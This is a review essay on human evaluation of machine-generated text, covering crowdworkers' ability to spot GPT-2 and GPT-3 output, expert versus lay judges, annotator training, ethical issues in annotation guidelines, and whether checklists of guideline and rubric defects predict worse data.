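In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers whether a person or a machine had written each of five passages. The passages were stories, news articles or recipes, and the machine was either OpenAI's GPT-2 or its successor, GPT-3. Each combination of text type and model had 130 workers, for a total of 780. They answered on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated" and explained their choices.

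Workers correctly judged whether a text was written by a human or a machine 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. In a sample of 150 explanations from the GPT-3 task, 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, and 25% concerned content. GPT-3 already wrote fluently, so form did little to distinguish its text from human writing. Workers also drew opposite conclusions from the same features, with some treating spelling mistakes as a sign of a human and others as a sign of a machine.

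Clark and colleagues then tried three brief kinds of training, each with new workers:

- **Instructions** told workers to look for repetition and factual errors and warned them that grammar, spelling and style could mislead.
- **Examples** gave them three practice passages, followed by the right answer and an explanation.
- **Comparison** paired each practice passage with one from the other source and asked which was the machine's.

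The table averages the results over the three types of text. The last column gives the share of answers that were "definitely" one or the other.

| Training | Correct | Judged human | "Definitely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 63% | 49% |
| Examples | 55% | 56% | 65% |
| Comparison | 53% | 52% | 53% |

Only the examples produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy overall, and the improvement was not significant for any single type of text. The examples also changed what workers paid attention to, as the share of reasons about content doubled to 50%. But confidence rose by about 14 percentage points and accuracy by only five. Brief training can evidently make annotators more confident without making them much more accurate, which is a danger for any guideline meant to teach expertise in a paragraph.

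An accuracy of 50% could also mean that the passages contained no usable clues. Later evidence suggests that practice matters, at least with newer models. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that such people recognise AI text accurately. However, the study was designed to find the upper limit of human ability, and its annotators were selected because they had done well on a trial. Most had a background in writing or editing. The study therefore does not show how much an average person would learn from using ChatGPT.

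### Teachers and crowdworkers

For *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer also gave their story-rating task to three English teachers. The teachers used the same interface and five-point scale as the crowdworkers. They rated all 200 human-written stories and, a week later, 200 stories by GPT-2, without being told that a machine had written the second set.

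The table shows how much higher the human-written stories scored on average than GPT-2's. For workers who saw one story at a time, the human score is the average of three runs on different days.

| Criterion | Workers, one story at a time | Workers, side by side | Teachers, one story at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.01 | 0.01 | -0.06 |
| Coherence | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.19 | 0.79 | 1.28 |
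| Likability | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

The teachers saw that GPT-2's stories were grammatical but often incoherent or off topic. Workers who rated stories one at a time barely noticed these problems. Workers with no more expertise who saw a human story and a GPT-2 story together found a difference about two thirds as large as the teachers did.

The teachers also had other stories to compare with. They reported needing 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, while most workers rated only one or two. The teachers had also rated all the human stories before they saw any of GPT-2's. They seem to have read more carefully too. Their average time per story rose from 70 seconds for human stories to 87 for GPT-2's, because they kept trying to work out what the author meant, while the workers' average fell from 135 seconds to 92. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the teachers'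 training from the effects of their practice on the task and their effort, although three certified teachers hired through the freelance platform Upwork also rated the human stories higher on everything except grammar.

Even the teachers sometimes lacked general knowledge that a story required. This was a common cause of disagreement when two of them met to discuss 60 cases in which their ratings differed most. Another cause was slang, which one teacher accepted as suitable for the story and the other marked as bad grammar. They reached agreement on 80% of the cases. Evaluators can fill in missing facts through discussion, but the guideline should include a rule on slang. The teachers themselves asked for a standard rubric.

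The teachers cost little more than the crowd workers. Rating 200 stories cost $144 on Mechanical Turk and $187.50 with the teachers, or $262.50 with teachers hired through Upwork. The gap may be much wider for doctors or lawyers.

### Experts and other readers since 2025

Newer models write well enough that experts and general readers can prefer different texts. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with master's-level training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers compared excerpts written by people and by AI. When the models worked only from a prompt, the trained readers strongly favoured the human excerpts for both style and quality. The general readers had no clear preference on style and favoured the AI excerpts on quality. The trained readers also agreed with each other more about quality, with a kappa of 0.41 compared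 with 0.08 among the general readers.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report a similar split between 28 expert judges and 131 lay judges. The experts chose human writing in 82.7% of comparisons with prompted models. After the models were further trained on an author's complete works, the experts chose the AI writing in 62% of comparisons. Lay judges preferred the AI writing in both cases.

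Readers can have different preferences without being mistaken. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found that one group of readers, mostly without literary training, gave weight to readability and variety of vocabulary. These are the right people to ask if a publisher wants to know which story the public will enjoy, and teaching them literary criticism would make their answers less useful for that purpose. They are less suited to judging literary craft, because their agreement is low and they attend to surface features.

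A gap between lay and expert ratings is easier to call an error when the criterion has a technical definition. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 components of empathy. It suggests that the crowdworkers gave speakers credit for good intentions, while the experts applied theories about what a supportive message should contain. The crowdworkers' higher ratings are a systematic error relative to the experts' definition.

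*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 165 crowdworkers with language models on text-labelling tasks from published research. Each crowdworker labelled 20 texts. The models agreed with the human coders about as much as those coders agreed with one another. The crowdworkers agreed with the coders less, possibly because the crowdworkers lacked knowledge or were inattentive.

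Expertise also matters more for some criteria than for others. Gehrmann and colleagues describe research in which crowdworkers struggled to judge whether a summary was useful or free of repetition, but could judge other qualities if researchers interpreted the results carefully.

### How one project trained its annotators

Some researchers now teach annotators the task before they begin. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes this training in detail. The paper presents GAMUT, a test of how completely AI models answer questions about photographs. Each of its 1,813 questions has a rubric with an average of about 15 pass-or-fail checks. A language model drafted the rubrics, and people corrected them.

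Recruits could not have known much of the vocabulary the work required, because Chen and colleagues had invented it. For example, an answer must include every fact on a "strict list", such as the core ingredients of a dish, but only some of the facts on a "flexible list", such as two of seven dishes that use an ingredient. An annotator who confused the two would penalise good answers for leaving out optional facts.

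Annotators first watched a video about the task and the tool. They then needed to score 90% on a quiz about the guidelines to continue. Each of the ten quiz items paired a true-or-false statement with a related multiple-choice question. After some practice examples, they attended two 45-minute training sessions, one on the structured rubrics and one on the pass-or-fail checks. Questions during the sessions led Chen and colleagues to clarify the guidelines further. Annotators could also reach the researchers through a chat channel. The researchers inspected 10% of completed work and returned it with comments, including advice on edge cases.

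A quiz can show that annotators know the rules, but not that they can apply them. For the separate job of choosing the questions, Chen and colleagues tested this ability more directly by requiring annotators to score 95% on sample tasks with known answers.

Training was not enough to prepare every annotator for the rubric work. Chen and colleagues report that a general pool of annotators could not improve on the model's drafts, so they relied on a small in-house team. They do not give figures for the general pool or compare annotators with and without the training, so it is unknown how much the in-house team or the training helped. Still, the case suggests that as models' drafts improve, the people who check them need to know more.

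### What oral training can hide

Such training can make a defective guideline appear to work. If a trainer explains a confusing term aloud, the annotators will score consistently, and the researchers may never notice that the written definition is unusable. The mismatched label names in Ruan and colleagues' own guideline may have gone unnoticed for this reason.

The fault reappears when someone has only the document, such as an annotator who joins late, an LLM judge that receives the guideline as its prompt, or a team repeating the study. Loakman and Lin worked from the published instructions and from clarifications obtained by the reproduction project's organisers, without contacting the original researchers directly. Anything the original annotators had learned in conversation was lost unless someone passed it on.

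Chen and colleagues partly met this objection by revising the guidelines after the question sessions. Answers given in a chat channel also need to be added to the guidelines, or annotators who saw them will follow different rules from those who did not. Some of what annotators learn in training is hard to write down as rules, such as the sense of a scale that the teachers developed over their first 10 to 20 stories. Researchers can still publish the practice texts, with the intended scores and the reasons for them, so that later annotators can get the same practice.

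## Ethical issues in instructions

A guideline can produce accurate scores and still wrong someone. For example, annotators might rate the fluency of machine-written summaries of hospital letters, with patients' names left in both the letters and the summaries. Even if the annotators understand the task and score accurately, the task exposes the patients' medical histories to strangers.

Ruan and colleagues give four examples of ethical issues that instructions can fail to address: privacy, cultural sensitivity, accessibility and misuse of the results. Their examples do not include the distress of annotators who have to read hateful or violent text, which later research has studied more closely. The worked example for the students concerns only privacy, which may be one reason they found ethical issues in so few guidelines.

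### Who is harmed and whether the scores suffer

Privacy matters first to the people who wrote the texts, who usually don't know that annotators are reading their work. Their loss of privacy therefore doesn't affect the scores, but a clumsy attempt to protect them could. If researchers replace every name in an article and its summary with "PERSON", annotators can't tell when the summary has confused two people, and its consistency score will be too high. Giving each person a distinct invented name would avoid this.

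Evaluation work can also compromise annotators' privacy. In *Beyond Fair Pay*, Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021) point out that people reveal something of their values and beliefs when they evaluate text. They also report that Amazon Mechanical Turk gave researchers a worker ID that Amazon used elsewhere on its sites, so a web search for the ID could lead to the worker's product reviews and then their name. Annotators who don't know who will see their answers may answer guardedly, for example by giving a middling score to a chatbot's criticism of their own government. This is conjecture, since Shmueli and colleagues did not measure it.

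It is easier to see how culturally insensitive instructions affect scores. If a guideline defines a friendly email as one that opens with the recipient's first name, a system that writes normal business Japanese will score badly. In a workshop described in *Queering the Audits* (2026), four participants examined a scenario in which annotators label content as harmful or not harmful. They gave examples of annotators unfamiliar with queer culture labelling drag performances and queer health discussions as harmful while passing equivalent heterosexual content. The participants did not count such errors, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite research in which annotators' social and political attitudes affected how they labelled sexism and misogyny.

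Researchers can recruit annotators who know the relevant culture. *SEA-Guard* (2026), a project on filtering unsafe content in South-East Asian languages, hired 32 native speakers of seven languages. However, researchers may have to ask personal questions to check that annotators are suitable, and *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) warns that collecting demographic details can invade privacy. *GENDIS* (2026), a study of YouTube comments about gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria, made its background questions optional and reported sensitive answers only in aggregate.

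Inaccessible instructions exclude people who could otherwise do the task. A colour-blind annotator may not be able to use a guideline that marks good examples in green and bad ones in red, and a screen reader may not be able to read instructions that exist only as an image. There is some evidence that non-native readers also have difficulty, since about a fifth of the crowdworkers whom Gadiraju and colleagues surveyed used a translator for most tasks. Excluding disabled annotators may also affect the scores, probably most when the criterion is ease of reading, though this is conjecture. For example, if nobody with dyslexia can do the task, the scores measure readability only for people without dyslexia.

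Misuse harms people after the annotators have finished. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) discusses software that looks for signs of depression in social media posts, where a false alarm or a missed case could hurt someone if others treat the result as a diagnosis. Similarly, a company might present crowdworkers' ratings of a chatbot's "helpfulness" as proof that its medical advice is safe, a claim that could be false even if the ratings are accurate. Misuse could affect the scores only if annotators foresaw it and changed their answers, which is again conjecture.

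### Comments on a public post

In Ruan and colleagues' main example, the instructions tell annotators to judge the sentiment of comments on a public social media post. The corrected version provides anonymised comments and states that the commenters consented.

Part of this repair changes the task, because annotators who receive an anonymised file cannot see the commenters' names and photographs, as they could if they visited the post. The assurance about consent, like the one in the film-review guideline, helps only if it is true.

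Suppose one team gets consent from every commenter and removes all the names, but doesn't mention this in its guideline. The guideline has the defect, although the team has wronged nobody. A second team copies comments without asking anyone, then tells its annotators in the guideline that the commenters consented. That guideline passes, although the team has lied. An auditor who read only the guidelines would get both cases wrong, because the ethical fault is in the protocol (what the researchers actually do).

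It would also be hard to make the assurance true. A post may have hundreds of commenters, many of whom would never answer a request for consent. Removing their names may not hide them either, since anyone can paste a distinctive comment into a search engine and find the original. *GENDIS* reproduces only a limited number of short comments and still acknowledges that its data could identify people. The project had no formal ethics review.

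Telling annotators that the commenters had consented is also unlikely to change the ratings. "Worst phone I've ever owned" is negative whether or not its writer agreed to take part in a study. The assurance might make an uneasy annotator more willing to do the work, but Ruan and colleagues did not test this.

### The research behind the category

Ruan and colleagues' source for this category is Mieskes (2017), *A Quantitative Study of Data in the NLP community*, which concerns datasets rather than guidelines. Mieskes checked 1,758 papers from five 2016 conferences by hand and found that 704 had collected new data or changed existing data. About 32.8% of the 704 (231 papers) used social media or other sensitive material, and only about 3.5% of those (roughly eight papers) reported anonymising it. Mieskes acknowledges that most of the others may have anonymised their data without mentioning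 it, but some clearly had not, because they printed people's user names or aliases.

Mieskes's figures are good evidence that researchers paid little attention to privacy, at least in what they wrote. They do not show that annotators need to be told about anonymisation, or that omitting it from a guideline makes scores less reliable.

The work of Shmueli and colleagues is more relevant to guidelines, since 43% of the crowdsourced tasks they found were evaluations. Of the 703 papers they identified from 2015 to 2020 that used crowdworkers, only 17% mentioned payment and only 14 (2%) mentioned an ethics review.

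Shmueli and colleagues argue that fair pay does not settle the ethical questions, because crowdworkers also risk psychological harm, disclosure of sensitive information and loss of anonymity. Researchers may unknowingly recruit children or other vulnerable people, and tasks designed like games may become addictive. The evidence for these risks is uneven. They cite a report of broadcast news annotators who had nightmares about their work, but present addiction only as a possibility.

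Shmueli and colleagues also ask whether crowdworkers count as "human subjects" under US research rules, which would generally require a review. The answer depends partly on whether the researcher obtains information about the worker. A fluency score is mainly about the text, but it may also reveal something about the person who gave it, and they call this a grey area. They say more firmly that an ethics board, not the researchers, decides whether a study is exempt from full review.

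Not every project follows this rule. For *MedFabric* (2026), a study of fabricated medical statements, researchers paid three trained annotators $50 an hour and obtained their consent during a call. They sought no ethics review because they judged the work posed no risk. They were probably right, since the annotators read text from published abstracts, but nobody outside the project checked. For *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol for Difficult NLU Data* (2021), researchers asked New York University's ethics board, which confirmed that such work was exempt from its oversight.

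### Harmful text and warnings

Evaluators may have to read disturbing text, for example when they judge whether a chatbot responds well to threats or racist abuse. In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who had designed crowdsourced tasks with sensitive content, 16 from industry and seven from universities. Some of them warned workers explicitly about hate speech. Others hinted at it with keywords such as "toxicity", or thought an honest task description was warning enough.

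One designer recalled a worker who said the content had given him post-traumatic stress disorder. Another noticed that workers gave more short, vague answers when they had not received an adequate warning. These accounts suggest that distress can make data worse, but they are designers' impressions, and a bored worker might also write short answers. Qian and colleagues did not measure the effect of warnings on workers or on data.

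If distressed annotators leave, the remaining scores can be biased. Suppose 100 annotators rate a chatbot's replies to abusive messages. Thirty have experienced similar abuse and would give the replies an average of 2 out of 5, while the other seventy would give them 4, for an overall average of 3.4. If twenty of the thirty find the messages too upsetting and leave, the average rises to 3.75, and recruiting more annotators in the same way would not correct the bias. The researchers may never learn why people left. One designer complained that the platform's feedback form appeared only at the end of a task, so workers who quit early never saw it.

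Some designers kept warnings vague because they feared that detailed ones would influence the answers. This concern is reasonable if the warning tells annotators what the researcher expects them to find, as "this chatbot makes racist remarks" does. A general warning that texts from any of the systems may contain racist language would reveal much less and still let people decide whether to take part.

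Recruiting suitable annotators can conflict with protecting them. Members of a group may be best able to recognise abuse aimed at it, but they then have to read that abuse for hours. Participants in *Queering the Audits* raised this concern about queer annotators. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) asked annotators about their own experiences of marginalisation as part of a task on possibly hateful posts, and several described discrimination or religious hostility. The study had ethics approval and participants could withdraw, but it still describes emotional labour as a burden on workers.

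Other projects limited the burden. *STEMTOX* (2025), a study of toxic memes, gave annotators only 50 items a day and held a daily 15-minute wellbeing session. *Directed Social Regard* (2026) obtained separate ethics approvals and signed consent before four temporary workers began reading potentially toxic text. *SEA-Guard* let annotators opt out if the material made them uncomfortable. Annotators can use a right to opt out only if someone tells them about it, whereas a daily limit protects them even if the guideline doesn't mention it. Those who know about the right may still be penalized for using it. One designer whom Qian and colleagues interviewed told workers they could leave at any time without harm, but those who did lost their pay.

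### Pay and disclosure

*Ethics Whitepaper* (2024) reports from older research that pay for crowdwork was "often below $2 an hour". Recent projects have paid much more, with *Directed Social Regard* paying $15 an hour and *SEA-Guard* paying $18. Both projects chose to publish their rates, so they may be more generous than most.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers evaluating models reported annotators' pay less often than papers building datasets did. They caution that failing to report pay does not mean the annotators were badly paid. Reporting of annotation details in general was improving before the ACL conferences introduced a checklist in 2022, and improved more slowly afterwards.

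NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has a checklist that *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026) reprints. The conference asks researchers to disclose their full instructions and any payment, and requires them to pay at least the minimum wage "in the country of the data collector". The term "data collector" is ambiguous. If a German university hires annotators in Kenya, it could refer to the university or the annotators, and the two countries' minimum wages are very different.

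It is less certain whether better pay produces better scores. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol for Difficult NLU Data* reports good results with well-paid workers but describes this as only weak evidence for paying well. Those workers also wrote data rather than rating it.

### Whether ethics belongs in the list

The best reason to keep ethical issues in a list of guideline defects is that other checks may miss them. All the university designers whom Qian and colleagues interviewed said their ethics boards had exempted their work from the stricter rules. Some industry designers had company policies on informing workers, but one said nobody would face consequences for ignoring them. The guideline is also a natural place to warn annotators and tell them how to leave, and a reviewer can check for that information in a few minutes. Some omissions may also affect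 the scores, if distressed annotators rush or drop out.

The argument for reviewing ethics separately is that a guideline contains too little of the evidence. Ruan and colleagues paid their students $9 an hour, above the local minimum wage, made participation voluntary, and checked the model-written guidelines for toxic language beforehand. They report all of this in their paper's ethics statement but none of it in the guideline the students read, so a strict labeller who saw only the guideline could have marked it as defective.

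A separate ethics review can also examine consent records, limits on exposure and plans for the results, and require changes to the study itself. If ethics is only one item on a reliability checklist, researchers may treat an ethical fault as a wording problem or dismiss it because it doesn't affect the scores. The hospital-letter study would then appear to have only one minor defect.

A guideline check can cover whether the instructions tell annotators what they will read, how to stop, whether they will still be paid if they do, and who will see their answers. Someone outside the research team should do a separate check of the protocol before annotators see any texts. That person should be able to stop the study even if its scores would be reliable.

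## Whether the categories are distinct and predict worse data

Checking a guideline for the eight defects takes time that researchers could spend collecting more judgements. It is worth that time only if three things are true:

1. People who check the same guideline find the same defects.
2. Those defects change annotators' judgements.
3. Repairing the defects improves the data.

Ruan and colleagues tested only whether people find the same defects. This matters because if checkers disagree, the result depends on who does the checking. They did not test whether the defects affect judgements, and if they don't, fixing them won't improve the judgements. They also did not test whether the repairs make a guideline too long for evaluators to read, in which case even a harmful defect may be best left alone.

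### One fault, two labels

The four students agreed well, but only after training and with daily corrections. One fault can fit two categories, so the definitions leave more room for disagreement than the students' kappas suggest.

A single omission can fit two categories. If a guideline asks which of two summaries is better and offers no "equal" option, it lacks a rule for ties, which Ruan and colleagues classify under edge cases. But if system A's summary always appears on the left, and undecided annotators tend to choose the left one, the omission also favours A and so fits the definition of unconscious bias. For example, if each system is better in 30 of 100 pairs and the other 40 are ties, and annotators choose A in 70% of the ties, A wins by 58 to 42 although the systems are equally good.

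Two checkers could both notice the missing option, but one might label it an edge case and the other a bias. A kappa calculated separately for each label would count this as two disagreements. The difference wouldn't matter to a researcher who only wanted to repair the guideline, since both checkers found the same gap. But it would make statistics about which defects are common less reliable, because they depend on which label the checkers prefer.

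The mismatched category names in the students' guideline make such splits more likely. "Edge Cases" becomes "Insufficient Coverage", which sounds much broader. A guideline that doesn't ask about accuracy has insufficient coverage, even though that omission has nothing to do with unusual text. "Lack of Rating Scale" is narrower than "Unclear Rating" because it doesn't obviously include criteria that a guideline names but never explains. "Lack of adaptability" describes rigid instructions but not complicated ones. One worked example adds to the confusion because its "Label" line lists an ambiguous definition and assumed prior knowledge, presumably as a wrong answer, but according to the explanation below it, the guideline has neither.

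Ruan and colleagues added "Others" to make the list complete, but it does so only by including every defect that the named categories leave out. The students used it for only 14 of the 466 guidelines, perhaps because the seven named categories cover nearly everything. They may also have stretched a named category to fit, or not looked for faults that weren't on the list. Their notes on each use of "Others" would be the natural place to look for a missing category.

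### An older checklist for survey questions

Survey researchers had a similar checklist 25 years earlier. Using the form in *Question Appraisal System QAS-99* (Willis and Lessler, 1999), a reviewer checks each draft question for 26 specific problems and a final "other", marks yes or no for each, and explains every yes in a note. The checks fall under eight headings: reading, instructions, clarity, assumptions, knowledge/memory, sensitivity/bias, response categories and other.

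Ruan and colleagues do not cite this system, but each of their categories has a fairly close counterpart in it.

| Category in the 2024 paper | Closest check for survey questions | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous definition | Respondents could interpret the question in several ways | Clarity |
| Unclear rating | Vague response categories | Response categories |
| Edge cases | Missing responses that some people would need | Response categories |
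| Prior knowledge | Undefined technical terms, or facts that respondents are unlikely to know | Clarity; knowledge/memory |
| Unconscious bias | The question implies a socially acceptable answer | Sensitivity/bias |
| Ethical issues | Embarrassing, very private or illegal subject matter | Sensitivity/bias |
| Inflexible instructions | Complicated instructions | Instructions |
| Others | Other problems | Other |

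The resemblance is some evidence that the categories describe faults that recur when people write questions for other people, but not that the boundaries between the categories are in the right place. The survey system treats a missing "equal" option as a fault in the response categories, which is a third possible category for it. The survey form also has a check for questions that ask two things at once. Ruan and colleagues have no category for these, though Howcroft and colleagues found 50 in published evaluations.

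Willis and Lessler accept that their problem types overlap and advise reviewers not to worry about it, because finding a problem matters more than classifying it. They compare the checks to a series of fishing nets, where one may catch what another misses. They also concede that reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether a survey question has a problem, since they have only experience and judgement to go on until someone tests it.

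*Questionnaire Pretesting Methods* (Rothgeb, Willis and Forsyth, 2005) measured how much reviewers disagree. Three researchers at each of three US survey organisations examined 83 questions about household expenses, transport and the environment. They used informal expert review, a version of the appraisal form, and cognitive interviews, in which an interviewer probes how a test respondent understands each question. Each researcher applied each method to a different questionnaire, so that every organisation covered every combination of method and questionnaire.

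The organisations flagged problems equally often but not always in the same questions. With the three methods pooled, kappa between pairs of organisations averaged about 0.3, far below the students' figures. Part of the gap comes from the interviews, because each organisation spoke to different people, and the scoring method may also have hidden some agreement. Still, the researchers were experienced and worked without a shared answer key, which is closer to how separate teams would use a list of defects.

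The appraisal form flagged a question in 98% of the reviews that used it, compared with about half for the other two methods. Rothgeb and colleagues suspect that many of these flags were false alarms. They note that a question had to pass all 26 checks to count as sound, and that a higher threshold, or weights for severity, might have given a very different result. Likewise, a longer list of categories would have raised Ruan and colleagues' figure of 77% without any guideline being worse.

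### Nine ways a rubric can fail

A newer list, *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), covers nine kinds of failure in rubrics, which language models often apply. It divides them between reliability and content validity (whether the criteria match what the task requires). The last column of the table shows which of the eight guideline categories is nearest to each.

| Failure | Definition | Concerns | Nearest guideline category |
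|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Evaluative words, such as "clear", with no objective standard | Reliability | Unclear rating |
| Ungrounded verification | Facts to check, with no reference, source or procedure | Reliability | Unclear rating, loosely |
| Non-atomic | Several requirements in one item, which prevents consistent partial credit | Reliability | Inflexible instructions |
| Missing criteria | A requirement of the task that no criterion evaluates | Content validity | None |
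| Rigid | Stricter or narrower requirements than the task sets | Content validity | Inflexible instructions |
| Redundant criteria | Two or more criteria that score the same behaviour | Content validity | None |
| Hackability | A top score is within reach of anyone who inflates a proxy, such as length | Content validity | None |
| Misaligned | Criteria that grade the wrong objective or rest on incorrect assumptions | Content validity | None |
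| Miscalibrated weighting | Points for secondary requirements can offset failure on the main one | Content validity | None |

Five of the nine have no real counterpart among the eight categories, and all five concern validity. Ruan and colleagues' list mostly covers whether annotators can understand the instructions and apply them in the same way. A guideline could meet all of those requirements and still have annotators rate the wrong quality, or omit the one that matters. Such omissions are common in rubrics. In one human-written set that Qi and colleagues examined, 47% of rubrics had missing criteria, although the percentages suggest that the set held only 19.

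RIFT, in turn, has no failure category for ethical issues, leading questions or assumed knowledge, possibly because it was developed from rubrics rather than instructions for crowdworkers.

Qi and colleagues describe how they built their list, which Ruan and colleagues largely do not. Three experts wrote free-form criticisms of rubrics, and GPT-5.2 proposed categories from these. The experts then revised the categories over four rounds, covering 85 rubrics, until they agreed that they were finding nothing new. But the procedure had previously stopped too soon, producing a list of only eight failures. That list treated "misaligned" and "rigid" as one failure, included another for rubrics that barely separate good responses from bad, and did not mention weighting.

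Weighting is the most interesting addition. In one example, a rubric for a memo on whether to freeze a project gives five points each for the correct filename, an error figure and clear headings, but only one point for the right recommendation. A memo that gives the wrong advice can therefore score 15 out of 16.

Qi and colleagues checked 60 human-written rubrics for this fault by comparing each criterion's weight with how essential a panel rated it. In 12 rubrics, the panel rated every criterion the same, so there was no ranking to compare with the weights. In 10 of the other 48, less essential criteria tended to carry more weight. Across all 48, the average correlation between weight and importance was only about 0.2.

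The panel, however, consisted of five personas simulated by GPT-5.5. The result shows that the rubric writers and a language model have different priorities, and it is not obvious that the model's are right. Some of the ten negative correlations may also be noise, since a rubric with a handful of criteria can easily produce a small one. The rubric writers still did much better than chance, since random weights would have made about half of the 48 correlations negative.

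A human evaluation has the same fault if its guideline requires annotators to combine several qualities into one score using bad weights, and high agreement among annotators would not rule out the fault.

### Whether defective guidelines go with worse data

Ruan and colleagues collected the agreement figures that papers reported and found that agreement generally falls as the number of defects rises. They give two examples but no correlation, and they do not say how many papers they compared. Jiang and colleagues (2020), whose guideline had no defects, reported a kappa of 0.807, while Roy and colleagues (2021), whose guideline had three, reported between 0.50 and 0.64.

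These papers differ in much more than their guidelines. Jiang and colleagues worked on matching sentences in simplified texts with the originals, and Roy and colleagues on the moral framing of political tweets. People would probably agree more about the sentences whatever the instructions said. Difficulty could also create the pattern across the whole collection, because a concept that is hard to judge is usually hard to define. The same pattern could appear if researchers who write good guidelines also train their annotators well. Kappa also depends on how evenly annotators use the labels, which varies by task. Comparing guidelines for the same task would remove some of these problems, and the released labels would allow it.

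Qi and colleagues report a similar link for rubrics. They checked whether a judge applying a rubric preferred the same response as people did. Rubrics averaged 3.66 kinds of failure where the two disagreed and 3.15 where they agreed. The correlation was 0.16, so the number of failures accounts for under 3% of the variation. This is better evidence than two hand-picked papers, but it doesn't show whether the failures caused the disagreement. Counting failures also gives trivial and fatal ones equal weight, which may partly explain why the link is so weak.

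Survey researchers have also compared reviewers' warnings with what happened when people answered the questions. Maitland and Presser (2018), in *How Do Question Evaluation Methods Compare in Predicting Problems*, tested expert review, the Question Appraisal System, cognitive interviews and two computer tools. They treated missing answers, slow answers, and behaviour such as asking what a question meant as signs of trouble. They found partial support for the idea that combining methods predicts such problems best.

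*A Comparison Of Ex-ante, Laboratory, and Field Methods for Evaluating Survey Questions* (Maitland, 2015) presents more detailed results from what appears to be the same project, using 88 questions from a 2006 survey with recorded interviews. Taken together, the problems with a question's meaning flagged by experts, the appraisal form and cognitive interviews predicted how often respondents asked for clarification. This is the nearest survey equivalent of an ambiguous definition confusing annotators.

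The appraisal form was less good at predicting whether answers were accurate. Maitland tested this with questions from other studies that had checked people's answers against records. Expert review alone explained 36% of the variation in accuracy between questions, the form 10% and cognitive interviews 7%. Expert review and interviews together explained 41%, and adding the form did not raise this. The form may predict less well because it flags almost everything and so does not separate serious faults from minor ones, while experts working without it mention only what worries them.

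These results apply only partly to the evaluation of generated text. Several of the best predictors were warnings that people would have trouble remembering something, such as past spending, but an annotator has the text on the screen and rarely needs to remember much. The studies still show that people can spot in advance some of the questions that will produce worse data, and that a checklist adds little if it flags nearly every question.

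### One task with eight sets of instructions

To find out whether better instructions cause better work, a researcher must change the instructions and nothing else. Wu and Quinn (2017), in *Confusing the Crowd*, did this with an Amazon Mechanical Turk task in which workers had to extract information from a picture and enter it in a required format, which included shortening web addresses.

The control version broke seven common rules for writing instructions. Each of the other seven versions followed one rule and broke the other six. A different group of 15 workers did each version, making 120 workers in all. The table shows how far each version differed from the control in accuracy and in uptake, which is the share of workers who accepted the task after seeing it. Uptake was highest for the control, so every uptake figure is a decrease. The accuracy figures are the published sizes of the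 differences and don't show whether accuracy rose or fell.

| Rule followed | Difference in accuracy | Fall in uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Use bullet points | 0.033 | 0.195 |
| Define the criteria and what each input means | 0.100 | 0.262 |
| Specify the format | 0.100 | 0.209 |
| Name the tools or methods to use | 0.300 | 0.182 |
| Give examples | 0.200 | 0.108 |
| Explain what gets work accepted or rejected | 0.033 | 0.454 |
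| Make each question answerable on its own | 0.200 | 0.199 |

No version was significantly more accurate than the control. A difference in accuracy had to reach 0.320 to count as significant, and the largest difference, for naming the tools, was 0.300. Wu and Quinn also found no significant differences in how long workers took or how much they enjoyed the task.

This is weak evidence that instructions don't matter, because a study with 15 workers per version could detect only very large effects. The data are compatible with anything from no benefit to a gain of about 0.6 from naming the tools. Wu and Quinn also compared the versions with each other and found that the tools version and the examples version both did better than the one with independently answerable questions. Many workers had forgotten to shorten the web addresses, which is the step the tools and examples addressed. Wu and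 Quinn also report a significant gap of 0.4 between the tools version and the one that explained acceptance. Their figures don't support this, since versions that differ from the control by 0.300 and 0.033 can be at most 0.333 apart, and a gap had to reach 0.372 to be significant.

The clearest effect was on uptake, which fell by 45 percentage points when the instructions explained what gets work accepted or rejected. This was the only significant fall. That version had 199 words, while the others averaged about 91, and Wu and Quinn think its length put people off. The mention of rejection may also have deterred them, since workers aren't paid for rejected work. Either way, those who still took the task may have been more patient or confident, so a difference in accuracy between this version and the control could have come from the workers rather than the explanation.

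The design fixes one defect in a guideline and leaves six others in place, whereas an audit would try to fix them all at once. Several repairs together might help more, or they might make the text so long that people stop reading. The task also had right answers, while judging how well a summary reads depends more on definitions and less on following a procedure, so the effect of each rule could be quite different there.

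Wu and Quinn had earlier asked workers to rate screenshots of 135 real tasks. Workers who found a task's instructions clear also tended to expect to answer correctly. But they gave both ratings on the same form without doing the task, so a good first impression could have raised both.

### Whether repairs help

Repairing ambiguous definitions has stronger support. Clearer instructions raised accuracy in Pradhan and colleagues' experiment with dog pictures and agreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment with hate speech. In both cases the researchers knew what they wanted annotators to do, which made the right repair easy to choose. Neither experiment tested a rule for ties, training on an unfamiliar tool or simplifying a rigid instruction.

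Knowing the list of defects does not reliably prevent them. When Ruan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write guidelines, the most successful of their five prompts produced 23 defective ones out of about 48. The same prompt with an added warning to avoid ambiguity, bias and the other defects produced 30. The increase could be chance, but the warning clearly did not bring a large improvement. Willis and Lessler likewise advise even expert designers to write their questions first and then go through the form, because knowing what to avoid is not enough.

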